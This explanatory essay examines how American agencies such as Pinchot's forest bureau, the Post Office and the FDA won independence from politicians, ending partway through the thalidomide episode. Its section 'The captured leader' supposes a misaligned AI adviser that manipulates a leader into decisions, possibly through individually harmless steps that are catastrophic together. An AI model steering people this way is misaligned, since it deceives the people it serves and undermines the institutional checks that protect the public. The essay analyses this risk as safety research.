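# Bureaucratic autonomy: how agencies win independence from leaders, and whether AI would weaken it

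## What bureaucratic autonomy is

In 1905 the US Congress transferred the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to a bureau of the Department of Agriculture led by Gifford Pinchot, the government's chief forester. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, had opposed the transfer and two years earlier had called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud" on the House floor. Pinchot won over Cannon's colleagues. Once he had the reserves, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the transfer act had not provided for, and his opponents in Congress complained but did little else.

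Pinchot had what political scientists call bureaucratic autonomy. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001), a history of three American departments, gives the definition that much later work starts from. Under this definition, officials have autonomy when they act on their own wishes and politicians and organized interests defer to them despite preferring some other action, or none.

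By this test, an agency has autonomy only if its leaders actually defer to it. An agency that does what its leaders already wanted shows no autonomy, and neither does an official who merely hides something from them. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, recalls that Gary Cohn, an economic adviser in the first Trump administration, took from the president's desk a letter that would have ended American membership of NAFTA, the trade pact with Canada and Mexico. A president who does not know the letter is missing has not deferred to Cohn. Cannon's allies, by contrast, knew what Pinchot was doing and said so loudly.

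Carpenter gives two conditions under which a politician who knows what an agency is doing and objects might still stand aside, and either may be enough. Overriding the agency would forfeit publicly recognized benefits of its abilities, or the agency has built a coalition around its programs that makes resistance politically damaging. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) quote both conditions in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*.

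The first condition depends on organizational reputation, which is what outside groups believe about an agency's abilities, intentions, history and mission. An agency wins no deference for skill that outsiders haven't noticed. The most important belief is that the agency is unique, meaning that no one else can provide what it does. Carpenter argues that an agency's autonomy will not be stable if politicians can easily find a good alternative to its plans. He also holds that strong reputations rested on actual ability in the agencies he studied. Bertelli and Busuioc are less sure that this holds generally, and they cite Britain's Financial Services Authority. Other countries copied its approach to bank regulation until the financial crisis showed how badly it had underestimated the risks, and the government then abolished the agency.

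The second condition depends on who is in the coalition. Pinchot's coalition included women's clubs, conservationists and western ranchers, who agreed on little else, so no party or region could dismiss it as the other side's lobby. An agency with a single client group is in a weaker position, because it may be free of politicians only by taking direction from an industry, which political scientists call capture.

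In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon object to making disagreement part of the definition. If an agency persuades its opponents, the disagreement disappears, and under Carpenter's definition the autonomy disappears too, even though changing a politician's mind is about the deepest influence an agency can have. They would call an agency autonomous if it forms its own goals, through a process that could have led it to differ from others, and has the capacity to carry them out. This seems right as a point about concepts, but an agency's independence changes what government does only when the agency and the leader want different things, and Carpenter's narrower definition is more useful for studying that situation.

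### Autonomy, discretion and legal independence

Discretion is the room for choice that a law or a superior deliberately gives an agency. Politicians grant it when they set the agency's task, and they can take it back. Carpenter, quoted by Caughey and colleagues, calls discretion "only a bare tendril of autonomy". Legal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal or a separate budget. Three American agencies of the early twentieth century, all from Carpenter's book, show how much an agency's autonomy can differ from its discretion and legal independence.

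Pinchot's bureau had autonomy without legal independence. It was part of an ordinary department under a cabinet secretary, but its freedom went well beyond what Congress had meant to give it. One senator asked how Pinchot had acquired a "right to legislate".

The Reclamation Service, in the Interior Department, had discretion but little else that autonomy requires. Under a 1902 act, the department received more than $100 million to spend as it saw fit on developing dry land in the West. Within about a decade the service had squandered the money, and Congress put all the service's projects under outside review and tight spending control.

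The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads, was legally independent but not autonomous. Its design was supposed to free it from party control, yet it took orders from whichever coalition dominated Congress. More discretion did not make it autonomous. In 1920 Congress told the commission to draw up a national plan for merging railroads, but it did not adopt one until 1929, and every year from 1926 to 1928 it asked Congress to relieve it of the job.

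Some writers don't distinguish autonomy from discretion. Bersch and Fukuyama (2023), in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, use "autonomy" for the degree of discretion that politicians should grant. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary of their research on Brazil from CDDRL, a Stanford research center, divides the term into independence from politicians and freedom from detailed rules. An agency can have much of one and little of the other. For example, officials might award waste contracts on merit, without pressure from a minister, but still find that the rules stop them from dealing with a sudden pile of garbage.

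Legal independence also differs from actual independence, which is how far a body decides without political direction in practice. Legal independence can end quickly. For ninety years, American law treated members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, as having for-cause protection, meaning a president could dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection violates the Constitution. Dozens of other commissions have similar rules, and the president can probably now dismiss their members at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But on the same day, the Court left Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central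 bank, in office while her lawsuit continues, although Trump had tried to dismiss her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

### How leaders control agencies

A leader has six main tools for changing an agency's course. The details here are from the United States, but most governments have some version of each.

- Through appointment, a leader puts people who share the leader's aims at the head of an agency, where they set its agenda.
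- Through dismissal, a leader removes officials who will not go along, and the threat alone can keep others in line.
- Through the budget, a leader proposes what each agency may spend and then controls the release of money the legislature has voted, holding it back for as long as the law allows.
- Through orders, a leader tells agencies what to do, what to stop doing, or how to read the law.
- Through reorganization, a leader or a legislature moves, merges, splits or abolishes agencies, so that a task passes to other hands. The forest transfer of 1905 was a reorganization, though there the official wanted it and the Speaker did not.
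- Through review of rules, a central office reads an agency's draft regulations before publication and can delay or rewrite them. In Washington the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, does this.

Leaders can use these instruments together. In February 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that extended the review of rules to the independent commissions. It also directed the budget office to adjust the commissions' spending to fit the president's priorities, and it made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every employee of the executive branch. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Bersch and Fukuyama write that some other democracies rely on stronger review after the fact, whereas the United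 States sets procedures in advance.

A leader can have the means to control an agency and still not get the result they want. Bednar reviews a long dispute among scholars over whether presidents really control what agencies do. The sceptics' case rests largely on career officials, who are hired on merit and stay when leaders change. The executive branch has more than two million civilian employees, and in 2017 the average full-time employee had served thirteen and a half years. Career officials vastly outnumber the president's political staff, know more about the subject and the procedure than the appointees above them, and are legally protected from being fired on partisan grounds. One study that Bednar cites, by Brian Feinstein and Abby Wood, found that agencies make rules more slowly when their heads and their career staff are ideologically opposed. This delays a leader but falls short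 of autonomy, because neither side has deferred to the other.

Protection against dismissal also has gaps. Bednar notes that presidents have moved headquarters to other cities and made workplaces hostile, which reduced the career staff without breaking civil-service law.

### The captured leader

AI safety researchers have come to the same subject through one of their own concerns, that a misaligned AI system could advise people in power. Such a system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. A captured leader is one whose decisions the system steers. The leader stays in office, signs the orders and may sincerely believe in them.

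Such an adviser has a hold on one person or a few. For government to act differently, the adviser has to convince the leader, the leader has to use the instruments of control, and officials then have to write the rule, release the money or make the arrest. If officials comply automatically, capturing a few people amounts to capturing the state, but otherwise the adviser has gained much less.

It is unclear what an AI adviser would ask for. In the comments on an online forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one participant asked what catastrophe an AI could talk people into that human advisers could not have brought about. The reply tentatively suggested a series of decisions that are harmless individually but catastrophic together. If that is more likely than a single outrageous instruction, it matters whether agencies also check ordinary instructions.

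Leaders' dependence on officials is already part of the argument about AI and political power. Forethought's newsletter piece *AI-enabled coups* says that governments' reliance on civil servants spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could end this reliance by replacing them with systems loyal to one person. The group's full study, *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers a head of state who relies on AI systems for strategy. The study is about people who use AI to seize power, so it bears only indirectly on an AI with aims of its own, but both cases involve leaders' dependence on officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry that doesn't involve a seizure of power. It argues that as AI takes over human labor and thinking inside states, people's influence over those states weakens, including their influence through voting.

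Autonomous agencies might limit a captured leader because Carpenter's two conditions depend on people other than the leader. If an adviser persuades a president that the food inspectors are incompetent, the public will still believe in the inspectors, and the coalition behind them will still defend them, until someone persuades or defeats those people as well.

The weakness in this argument is that deference is the leader's own choice, and it depends on the leader caring about the consequences of overruling the agency. Ordinary politicians care because they want to win elections. An adviser indifferent to the next election could steer a leader into accepting consequences that Cannon's colleagues would not accept. Reputation would then protect the agency only through other people who still care about those consequences, such as legislators and judges. Legal independence and the slowness of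 redirecting a large staff would matter more in that case than they do in Carpenter's history.

Autonomy also faces a democratic objection, because an agency that can resist a captured president can resist one who is carrying out what the voters asked for. Bertelli and Busuioc argue that a strong reputation discourages politicians from overseeing an agency at all, so the most powerful agencies may face the weakest checks, and that the groups behind an agency need not represent the public. Trump's 2025 order rests on a similar premise, that officials with vast executive power must answer to the elected president. Even if autonomy is a safeguard, it will sometimes protect officials who are wrong.

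### Two questions and the evidence on them

The first question is which parts of government a captured leader could not redirect quickly. The second is whether AI would remove the reason leaders defer to agencies, by making expertise available to any leader who asks for it. If a president can get an agency's knowledge elsewhere in an afternoon, the agency no longer has the unique expertise that was part of Pinchot's advantage.

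All the evidence on deference comes from human leaders with human advisers, and autonomy is hard to observe even in those cases. Caughey and colleagues point out that a perfectly obedient agency that its leaders never punish looks the same in the data as a perfectly autonomous one that they cannot punish. Counting how often leaders overrule agencies is therefore a poor way to measure autonomy.

Archival research handles this problem better than any other method, because letters and memoranda can show who wanted what first and who then gave way. Carpenter collected more than fifty thousand pages of primary documents and data on more than seven thousand civil servants. But archival studies cover few cases, and Caughey and colleagues doubt that conditions from the America of 1900 carry over unchanged to other settings. Formal models reduce the leader's choice to an inequality between what the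 agency knows and how far its aims differ from the leader's. They suit the question about AI because one can change the leader's other sources of knowledge and work out what follows. However, they do not provide real-world values for the quantities in them.

Surveys and personnel records cover many agencies at once. Bednar's data include over 115 million federal personnel records, which allow comparisons of staff expertise and experience across the government. Survey answers about influence, however, are still opinions. Research on central banks compares countries and can test whether legal independence is associated with different outcomes, but a statute may not describe practice accurately. Recent confrontations are few, and some are still in court, but they are the only evidence that shows a leader using several of the instruments against unwilling agencies within months. They are therefore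 the most direct evidence of how quickly a leader can act.

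## Archival evidence from three American departments, 1862–1928

In the decades around 1900, the Department of Agriculture and the Post Office began designing their own national policies and getting Congress to accept them. The Interior Department, which controlled the public lands and paid out billions of dollars in veterans' pensions, looked better equipped to do this than either of them, but it almost never did. Carpenter compared the three departments to find out why.

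All three departments were at least a generation old by 1900, and Congress neither broke up nor merged any of them during the period, so Carpenter could follow the same organizations throughout. Agriculture was the government's main scientific department and one of its smallest. The Post Office had few scientific credentials and was enormous. Carpenter's earlier article, *State Building through Reputation Building* (2000), reports that it employed far more Americans in peacetime than any other agency. Neither scientific skill nor size can therefore explain why both won autonomy. Rural support cannot explain it either, since Interior had deep roots in the West and the countryside, while the Post Office's keenest lobbyists were moral reformers, merchants and railroads. Comparing three cases can rule out explanations in this way, but it is much weaker at confirming the one that remains.

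Most earlier historians of the American state had worked from roll-call votes, congressional debates, presidential biographies and court decisions, which are easy to obtain but rarely show who drafted a law or who resisted it in private. Carpenter used the agencies' papers, the files of the congressional committees that oversaw them, the letters of presidents and members of Congress, and several state archives. He admits that histories of a single agency go deeper than a comparison of three can.

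### How a bureau wins deference

Carpenter's explanation starts with the chiefs of bureaus, the specialized offices that make up a department. Department secretaries usually left with the president who had appointed them, but a bureau chief could stay for decades. *Personnel Is Policy*, an American Affairs essay on how governments organize expertise, notes that this was unusual at the time. Incoming presidents replaced more than ten thousand officials in the Post Office alone to make room for party workers, yet they left Agriculture's bureaus to specialists who served under both parties. In the 1910s, two-thirds of Agriculture's bureau chiefs held graduate degrees. They hired through contacts at state agencies and at the land-grant universities, federally backed state colleges that taught farming and engineering. Bureaus that hired this way developed their own outlook, independent of both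 parties.

A chief with such a staff would start with a small experiment. Trying a program in a few towns costs little, so Congress has little reason to stop it, and if it works, the bureau has results that nobody else can show. The chief then publicizes those results through newspapers and through groups the bureau's staff already know, such as professional societies, farm organizations, women's clubs and moral reformers. Each group backs the program for its own reasons. Once the backers come from both parties and from several regions and classes, no party leader can make them withdraw their support. Members of Congress who dislike the program then lose less by letting it grow than by fighting it. By the end of the 1920s, experiments that had looked unlikely to survive in 1900 were settled national policy.

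Experiments alone did not have this effect. *Postal Enterprise* (Kielbowicz, 2000), a history of innovation in the mails, describes how Postmaster General Joseph Habersham bought three schooners in 1798 and began carrying mail along the coast, apparently on his own initiative. The service was expensive, did little to speed up delivery, and lasted sixteen months.

Besides a diverse coalition, an agency needs a unique ability to do its work. If another body could do the work as well, politicians could hand it over and still keep the program's supporters happy.

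Carpenter's account risks being circular. Caughey and colleagues point out that the book's fuller definition of autonomy already requires distinct aims, unusual ability and political legitimacy, with legitimacy resting on a broad coalition. If autonomy includes having a coalition, then it follows from the definition that autonomous agencies had coalitions. The way to avoid this problem is to examine deference separately, asking in each case whether politicians wanted something different from the agency and gave way.

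### Forests, food and drugs

Gifford Pinchot's campaign for the forest reserves passes that test, some parts more clearly than others. In 1903 members of the House Public Lands Committee applauded Speaker Cannon's attack on the transfer and voted with him. By 1905 pivotal members of the same committee had joined Pinchot's coalition, which also included the National Board of Trade. Pinchot had also convinced much of the press that no other body knew as much about forestry as his bureau, which eventually mailed more than nine million circulars a year. One politician complained that Congress normally found out what the people wanted and then legislated, whereas Pinchot reversed the order.

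Pinchot's reputation for unique skill depended partly on his competition. In 1905 Congress could have left the reserves with Interior, which already had custody of them, but Interior was a weak manager. Decades later, in a passage quoted in American Affairs, Pinchot recalled that Interior's General Land Office had done no research at all and had handled the public lands scandalously, though he was hardly a neutral witness. If Interior had employed good foresters, the same coalition might have settled for them.

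The fees that Pinchot charged after the transfer are better evidence of autonomy than the transfer itself. Congress let the fees stand despite protests from Cannon's allies, whereas a majority in Congress had come to support the transfer by 1905.

Harvey Wiley, who ran Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, spent twenty years campaigning for a national law against adulterated food and drugs. Republican Congresses voted the bill down in the late 1890s and again in the early 1900s, with Cannon among its opponents. Wiley and his colleagues sent Congress data from their studies and lectured around the country, and by 1905 "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. More than one hundred organizations backed the bill, including the American Medical Association, the Grange (a national farmers' organization), the Women's Christian Temperance Union, state food officials and the analytic chemists' association.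 The General Federation of Women's Clubs and the National Board of Trade, which had both supported Pinchot, also supported Wiley.

To break up this alliance, a party leader would have had to satisfy doctors, farmers, temperance campaigners and businessmen at the same time. Cannon's allies dropped away one by one, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906. Wiley and his associates had written it, a clear break with nineteenth-century practice. Republicans controlled Congress both when it rejected the bill and when it passed it, so a change of party control does not explain the reversal.

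It is harder to tell whether the members who switched were deferring or had changed their minds. Some presumably disliked the bill as much as ever but feared voters more, while others may have believed Wiley's data. Later events provide slightly clearer evidence. Opponents who plainly still disagreed tried to restrict the department's activities, but the groups behind the act defended Wiley's bureau, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration, and defeated them.

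### Morals, savings and parcels

The Post Office's autonomy is harder to explain by expertise, because the department was the government's largest source of party jobs. Its reputation rested at first on protecting public morals. Postal officials were the main force behind an 1873 law against mailing pornography and an 1890 law against lotteries. Anthony Comstock, an anti-vice campaigner, enforced the 1873 law for the department. With the support of prohibitionists, wealthy members of vice-suppression societies and doctors who opposed abortion, he repeatedly got Congress to extend the department's powers under these laws.

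After 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use Comstock's policing powers against their political opponents, but postal officials refused. Carpenter gives the episode only a sentence in the book's introduction, but it is the closest of these cases to the problem of a captured leader. It also shows that agencies people would not admire today can have autonomy. Carpenter describes the Post Office under Comstock as the most feared moral police the country had known.

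The department's later programs took longer. In the early 1890s Congress resisted new services, citing the department's large deficit. Postal officials reduced the deficit and built ties with newspapers, farmers' groups, moral reformers and business. Their campaign for savings banks in post offices drew on the banking panic of 1907 and on European immigrants' distrust of private banks. The American Bankers Association fought the plan for nearly three years, with lobbying in Washington and an immense amount of printed matter, according to *Postal savings*, an early history of the system. The bankers failed to stop the plan or to narrow the department's discretion. From 1910 the department ran savings banks in nearly every post office that sold money orders.

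The savings banks are rather weak evidence of deference, though. *Postal savings* reports that eight postmasters general had recommended them and that nearly forty years of discussion passed before President William Howard Taft signed the bill in June 1910. If officials could simply get what they wanted, it should not have taken so long. When the bill did pass, the president wanted it. According to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Republicans had largely come to favor postal savings, while Democrats preferred government insurance of ordinary bank deposits. The department and its allies therefore defeated an industry without having to defeat the party in power. The act also put the system under a board on which the postmaster general sat with the treasury secretary and the attorney general.

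Parcel post has some of the same ambiguity. Before 1913 private companies carried most packages, and retailers' associations argued that the Post Office was badly equipped for the work and would run up larger deficits. Wells (2025), in *Rural Free Delivery*, notes that Congress approved parcel post in 1912, ten years after it permanently approved rural mail delivery. Congress also gave the postmaster general unprecedented authority to set package prices, and by 1913 the department had taken a good deal of business from private firms.

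Postal officials also had powerful allies who wanted these services anyway. Kielbowicz traces the demand to the Populists, a farmers' movement that emerged in the 1880s, and to the Progressive reformers who followed. Both groups wanted government banks, package delivery, telegraphs and telephones, and by 1912 they had won the banks and the packages. The campaign for a postal telegraph lasted about eighty years and failed, even though Postmaster General John Wanamaker supported it. Looking only at the department's successes therefore overstates its power. Kielbowicz places the department somewhere between control and autonomy. Congress could intervene in virtually any postal matter if it cared to, but the department held most of the relevant information and expertise and could partly engineer Congress's consent.

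### Why Interior failed

A simple theory of bureaucratic power would predict that the Interior Department was powerful. An 1879 law gave it billions of dollars to distribute to Civil War veterans, and its pensions went to men and women of every class in every state. It also regulated the public lands.

Carpenter finds that pension work weakened the Interior Department and never led to any sustained innovation. In running the pensions, the department did the bidding of Republicans in Congress and of the Grand Army of the Republic, the main organization of Union veterans. When it proposed to centralize the system, it got no response. People who receive money through an agency do not automatically form a coalition behind it. A veteran who got a larger pension had reason to thank the party that voted for it, and another office could have mailed the check just as well.

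The Reclamation Service got a second chance to build a reputation and, as the previous section described, wasted the money. Hostile politicians were not the problem at the start, since the irrigation law of 1902 had passed both houses by wide margins, according to the agency's *Brief History of the Bureau of Reclamation*. The service began about thirty projects in its first five years. Wiley and the postal officials had started with studies and trials, which gave them results to show before they asked for real power. The Reclamation Service received its power first and had to build a reputation while spending large sums in public. This contrast suggests that the order mattered, but the service may not have been able to start small, because irrigation works are hard to build on the scale of a village mail route.

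### Why merit hiring was not enough

Carpenter argues that civil-service reform was not enough to make any agency autonomous, although some historians give it most of the credit for bureaucratic independence. The Pendleton Act of 1883 replaced party patronage with hiring by merit in part of the federal government, and presidents later extended it. The timing supports Carpenter's argument, because the government completed serious enforcement of the act only between 1908 and 1920, after Pinchot and Wiley had won their main victories.

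More generally, merit hiring covers clerks and specialists, but presidents still choose top officials with the Senate's consent, and organized interests can influence those choices. Courts can still limit what an agency does, and Congress can still write its instructions in detail. The Interstate Commerce Commission was free of patronage in principle but still followed the majority in Congress, as the previous section described. A 1913 law required it to value the country's railroads. Politicians expected results in ten years, but even crude estimates took until 1933.

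Merit hiring did make agencies better at their work. *Strengthening State Capacity* studies post offices in more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905, using the reform's arrival at different offices at different times to measure its effects. Offices under the merit system made fewer delivery errors, handled more mail per worker at lower unit cost, and lost fewer staff. Such gains give an agency the ability it needs to earn a good reputation. In Carpenter's view, an agency's aims and outside allies had to come from elsewhere, usually from how the particular bureau recruited its people.

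### The dispute over rural mail

In 1890 about 65 percent of Americans lived in the countryside and had to collect their mail from a post office, often a counter in the general store. The storekeeper doubled as postmaster and owed the job to the local member of Congress. These postmasters, about 77,000 in all, handled the mail and also worked for the party. Rural free delivery, which brought letters and newspapers to the farm, made many of them unnecessary. Historians therefore need to explain why Congress approved it when doing so meant giving up a large supply of party jobs.

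Carpenter argues in *State Building through Reputation Building* that postal officials "conceived, planned, lobbied for and secured" the program. Wanamaker, a department store founder, became postmaster general in 1889. He met farm groups, urged farmers to petition Congress, and ran a trial in which 40 of 46 post offices had increased their revenue by April 1892. August Machen, who later took charge of free delivery, kept the experiments going and required any community that wanted a route to petition its representative. In an 1899 trial in Carroll County, Maryland, which Wells considers decisive, the department closed 63 of the county's 94 post offices and sent out carriers instead. Postal revenue rose by 23 percent, and the net cost was $236 for the year. In Carpenter's account, Congress could hardly refuse the program after so many petitions and successful trials.

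Kernell and McDonald (1999), in *Congress and America's Political Development*, had already given almost the opposite explanation. They argued that members of Congress now wanted long careers and had to win over voters directly, so a visible service helped them more than a few loyal storekeepers did. Samuel Kernell then examined Carpenter's evidence in his own reply, starting with Wanamaker's record. After his successful trial, Wanamaker asked for a much larger program, and Congress ignored him. Kernell attributes this to the Democrats, who had won the House in 1890 by 235 seats to 88 and did not want to help a prominent Republican with his favorite project. Wanamaker later called Congress the "real boss" of the department.

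For the next few years, Kernell continues, Congress pushed for delivery to farms and the department resisted, so the department was not imposing its own program. In 1893 Tom Watson, a populist member from Georgia, obtained $10,000 for the service. The new postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, thought the idea extravagant and would not spend the money. Congress doubled the sum to $20,000 and ordered Bissell to produce a plan, but the department balked again. Bissell's successor, William Wilson, agreed to a trial in 1896 with obvious misgivings, and Congress doubled the money again, to $40,000.

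After the election of 1896, Republicans held the presidency and both houses. Congress soon voted $150,000 and left most of the details to the department. Kernell concedes that he and McDonald wrongly presented this as Congress's initiative and missed that the postmaster general had asked for the money in his annual report. But he does not think the request shows autonomy, because the same party now ran both branches and wanted the same thing, so Congress could delegate without worrying about the result.

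Kernell reinterprets the department's cleverest moves in this light. The petition rule let representatives take credit for new routes while leaving the department to take the blame for refusals. In 1901 the department proposed closing village post offices where new routes had replaced them. Carpenter thinks postal officials forced this choice on Congress. Kernell suspects that many members were glad to see the postmasters go, as long as someone else removed them.

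His strongest evidence is the distribution of routes. Kernell and McDonald analyzed the early allocations statistically and found that Republican freshmen facing difficult campaigns in 1900 received the most routes. They estimated that a Republican who had just taken a seat from a Democrat by a tiny margin could expect about seventeen routes in his district if he was running again, and nine if he was retiring. Democrats who had taken seats from Republicans could expect one or two. Members also pressed for service that would help their campaigns. In 1902 Charles Landis, a Republican from Indiana, told Machen that he wanted the service in one county "humming along" when he campaigned there.

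In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter disputed Kernell's suggestion that petitions had come in steadily from farmers. The surges in demand followed the department's own actions. Petitions began arriving in large numbers with Wanamaker's appeal in 1891, rose and fell during the decade, and increased sharply only after 1898, when Machen and a colleague published a call for petitions as a condition of getting a route.

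He also disputed Kernell's sequence of funding requests. Kernell had written that the $10,000 Bissell scorned was the sum Wanamaker had requested two years before. According to Carpenter, Wanamaker had asked for money for an experiment without naming that figure, and the House chose to give $10,000. After the trials had gone well and petitions had arrived, Wanamaker raised the request to $6 million, but Congress refused to grant it. Bissell then decided that a program with so little money was a waste of time. On this reading, the department Kernell describes was reluctant because Congress had provided so little money.

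Carpenter's last point is that Congress usually delegates power to agencies that already exist, whereas political scientists' models usually have Congress create an agency and assign its task at the same time. He cites David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's count of the laws that delegated power between 1947 and 1992, in which 79 percent of the delegations went to existing agencies. Such an agency has a reputation and allies before Congress decides what to ask of it, and can influence that decision.

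### What the dispute settles

Carpenter's argument about the petitions is more convincing, because their timing is hard to explain unless the department was organizing the demand for rural delivery. But the department did not invent that demand, since Wells dates the Grange's interest in rural delivery to the 1870s.

The evidence from 1893 to 1896 supports Kernell's account. In those years Congress wanted some rural delivery, the department's leaders wanted none, and the department eventually gave way. Carpenter may be right about why Bissell refused, since even the doubled appropriations were tiny beside $6 million, but that would not show that the department created the program. Carpenter says that lower-ranking postal officials still supported the idea, but they could not act on it while their superiors opposed it.

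The route figures show that members of Congress got what they wanted, but they don't show who decided on the routes. Kernell acknowledges that the records do not settle how the department assigned routes or where the petition rule came from. Postal officials had at least one criterion of their own. They turned down districts where few people could read, because they needed to show Congress revenue. Since literacy was lowest in the Democratic South, this could account for part of the Republican advantage, but it can hardly explain why a Republican running again got nearly twice as many routes as one retiring. Carpenter writes in his reply that spending on routes leveled off after 1908 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted, and rose after 1912 because Democrats felt they were owed some.

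Rural delivery therefore does not establish that the Post Office was autonomous. After 1896 no important leader wanted something different from the department and gave way. When leaders and an agency agree, we can't tell from the record whether the leaders deferred to the agency or willingly delegated to it. Kernell does grant that the Post Office became much more professional in the 1890s, and that Congress might otherwise have thought it too risky to leave the program in its hands. Both men accept that a capable agency gets more freedom, but they disagree about whether it can keep that freedom when politicians want something else.

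Only cases of open conflict can show whether an agency's reputation protects it from a leader determined to change its course, and there are fewer of them than the list of programs suggests. The clearest are Pinchot's fees and the postal officials' refusal to go after Roosevelt's opponents. Wiley's law comes next, because its opponents had beaten it before and some kept fighting it after it passed. Postal savings and parcel post show a department and its allies defeating banks and retailers, which is a different kind of achievement. American Affairs argues that mostly "there was no fight to begin with", because the agencies were useful and politicians knew it. That is probably true of ordinary years, but it also means that many respected agencies have never had their protection tested.

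The evidence covers three departments in one country, at a time when Congress was giving up patronage and the federal government was taking on many new tasks. Carpenter left out the military and the State Department, where presidents have more constitutional authority. The successes were also slow. Wiley needed twenty years, so an agency that lacks a coalition when a hostile leader arrives is unlikely to build one in time.

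The politicians who gave way were mostly legislators. Pinchot had Roosevelt's support against Cannon, which made him much safer than a chief whom the president wants to remove. Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910 after a public quarrel over the Interior Department's handling of public land, but the national forests stayed with the Department of Agriculture.

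## Archival evidence from the Food and Drug Administration

Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry grew into the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's next large history, follows the agency into the twenty-first century and explains how an office that policed labels came to decide which medicines Americans can buy. It covers enough time to show the agency's reputation weakening as well as growing. The book appeared fifteen years before a president's appointees began overruling the agency's staff on a large scale, so those events are a fair test of the theory.

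Carpenter spent twelve years on the research and used more than a hundred archival collections, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*. Many belonged to outsiders, including drug companies, medical associations, research hospitals and foreign regulators. These outside records matter because an agency's own files are a poor guide to what others think of it. However, the book does not compare the FDA with an agency that failed to win autonomy, whereas the earlier study included the Interior Department.

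### Four sides of a reputation

In Carpenter's theory, an agency's reputation is always what a particular audience believes about it, and an audience is a group whose opinion matters to the agency. Doctors, patients, drug companies and legislators may believe different things about the same agency. In *Science and Politics at the FDA*, a 2010 interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, he said an agency can show a "good cop face" to one audience and a "bad cop face" to another.

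Daniel Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four parts. *Drug Kingpin*, a mostly critical review in Issues in Science and Technology by the former FDA official Henry Miller, quotes his definitions.

- Performance is whether the agency gets its decisions right. The FDA's best-known success is its refusal to let thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, onto the American market.
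- Technical skill is whether the agency has the knowledge and methods to get decisions right. The FDA insisted on randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug, when only parts of the industry used them.
- Procedure is whether the agency follows the steps that law and science prescribe. Under Marty Makary, commissioner in 2025 and 2026, the FDA removed old warnings from some hormone replacement products without the usual meeting of outside advisers. A decision like that can be medically right and still damage this side of a reputation.
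- Morality is whether the agency shows compassion to the people its decisions affect and stays free of improper influence. AIDS patients attacked the FDA on this ground in the 1980s, when they were dying and could not get experimental drugs.

An agency sometimes has to disappoint one side to satisfy another. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug center, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it worked. Critics took the decision as a sign that the agency was too close to patient advocates.

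### One drug application and three kinds of power

Carpenter argues that a good reputation supports three kinds of power, and an ordinary drug application involves all of them.

Conceptual power is the ability to set the terms and methods of drug testing, and it is the first kind of FDA power that a company encounters. The company has to plan its trials in the three phases that the FDA laid down and choose an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug. In 1982 Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, did not ask whether the FDA would accept its endpoints, and the agency rejected the product. A former employee of the FDA's drug center retells the story from the book in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

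Gatekeeping power is the ability to keep a product off the market until the agency approves it. It affects companies even when the agency does nothing, because they abandon drugs halfway through testing if they expect a refusal. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the press rarely reports these decisions.

Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something. FDA officials can set manufacturing requirements, inspect the factory that will make a drug, and demand further trials after approval.

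Congress wrote the FDA's veto and its power to issue orders into law, but no statute explicitly grants it conceptual power. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that their drugs work, and FDA officials then decided what "work" meant and what evidence would prove it. Other countries copied many of those decisions.

These are all powers over companies and researchers, though, and an agency that intimidates an industry may still have to obey a president. Gatekeeping power may even attract interference, because whoever controls the commissioner controls access to a very large market.

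### Two disasters and two laws

Carpenter thinks modern American drug law owes more to the FDA and its allies in Congress than to the two disasters often credited with producing it, because the agency and its allies shaped how the public understood those disasters. Asterisk summarizes both episodes.

In 1937 more than a hundred people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that had reached the public without proper testing. FDA staff worked intensively to recover the rest from shops and medicine cabinets, which prevented many more deaths. The agency, then still part of the Department of Agriculture, had already been asking for the power to approve drugs before sale. The deaths drew limited press coverage at first. Most of the victims were Black men, whom the newspapers largely ignored. Then a report that the department helped write drew attention to the death of a young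 white girl. Public sympathy pushed Congress to act, and from 1938 companies needed the FDA's agreement that a drug was safe before they could sell it.

Thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, declined to approve it for sale in the United States, although about 20,000 Americans took it in clinical trials and a few of their children had birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, was then holding hearings on drug reform. The FDA had helped draft a bill, but the bill had stalled.

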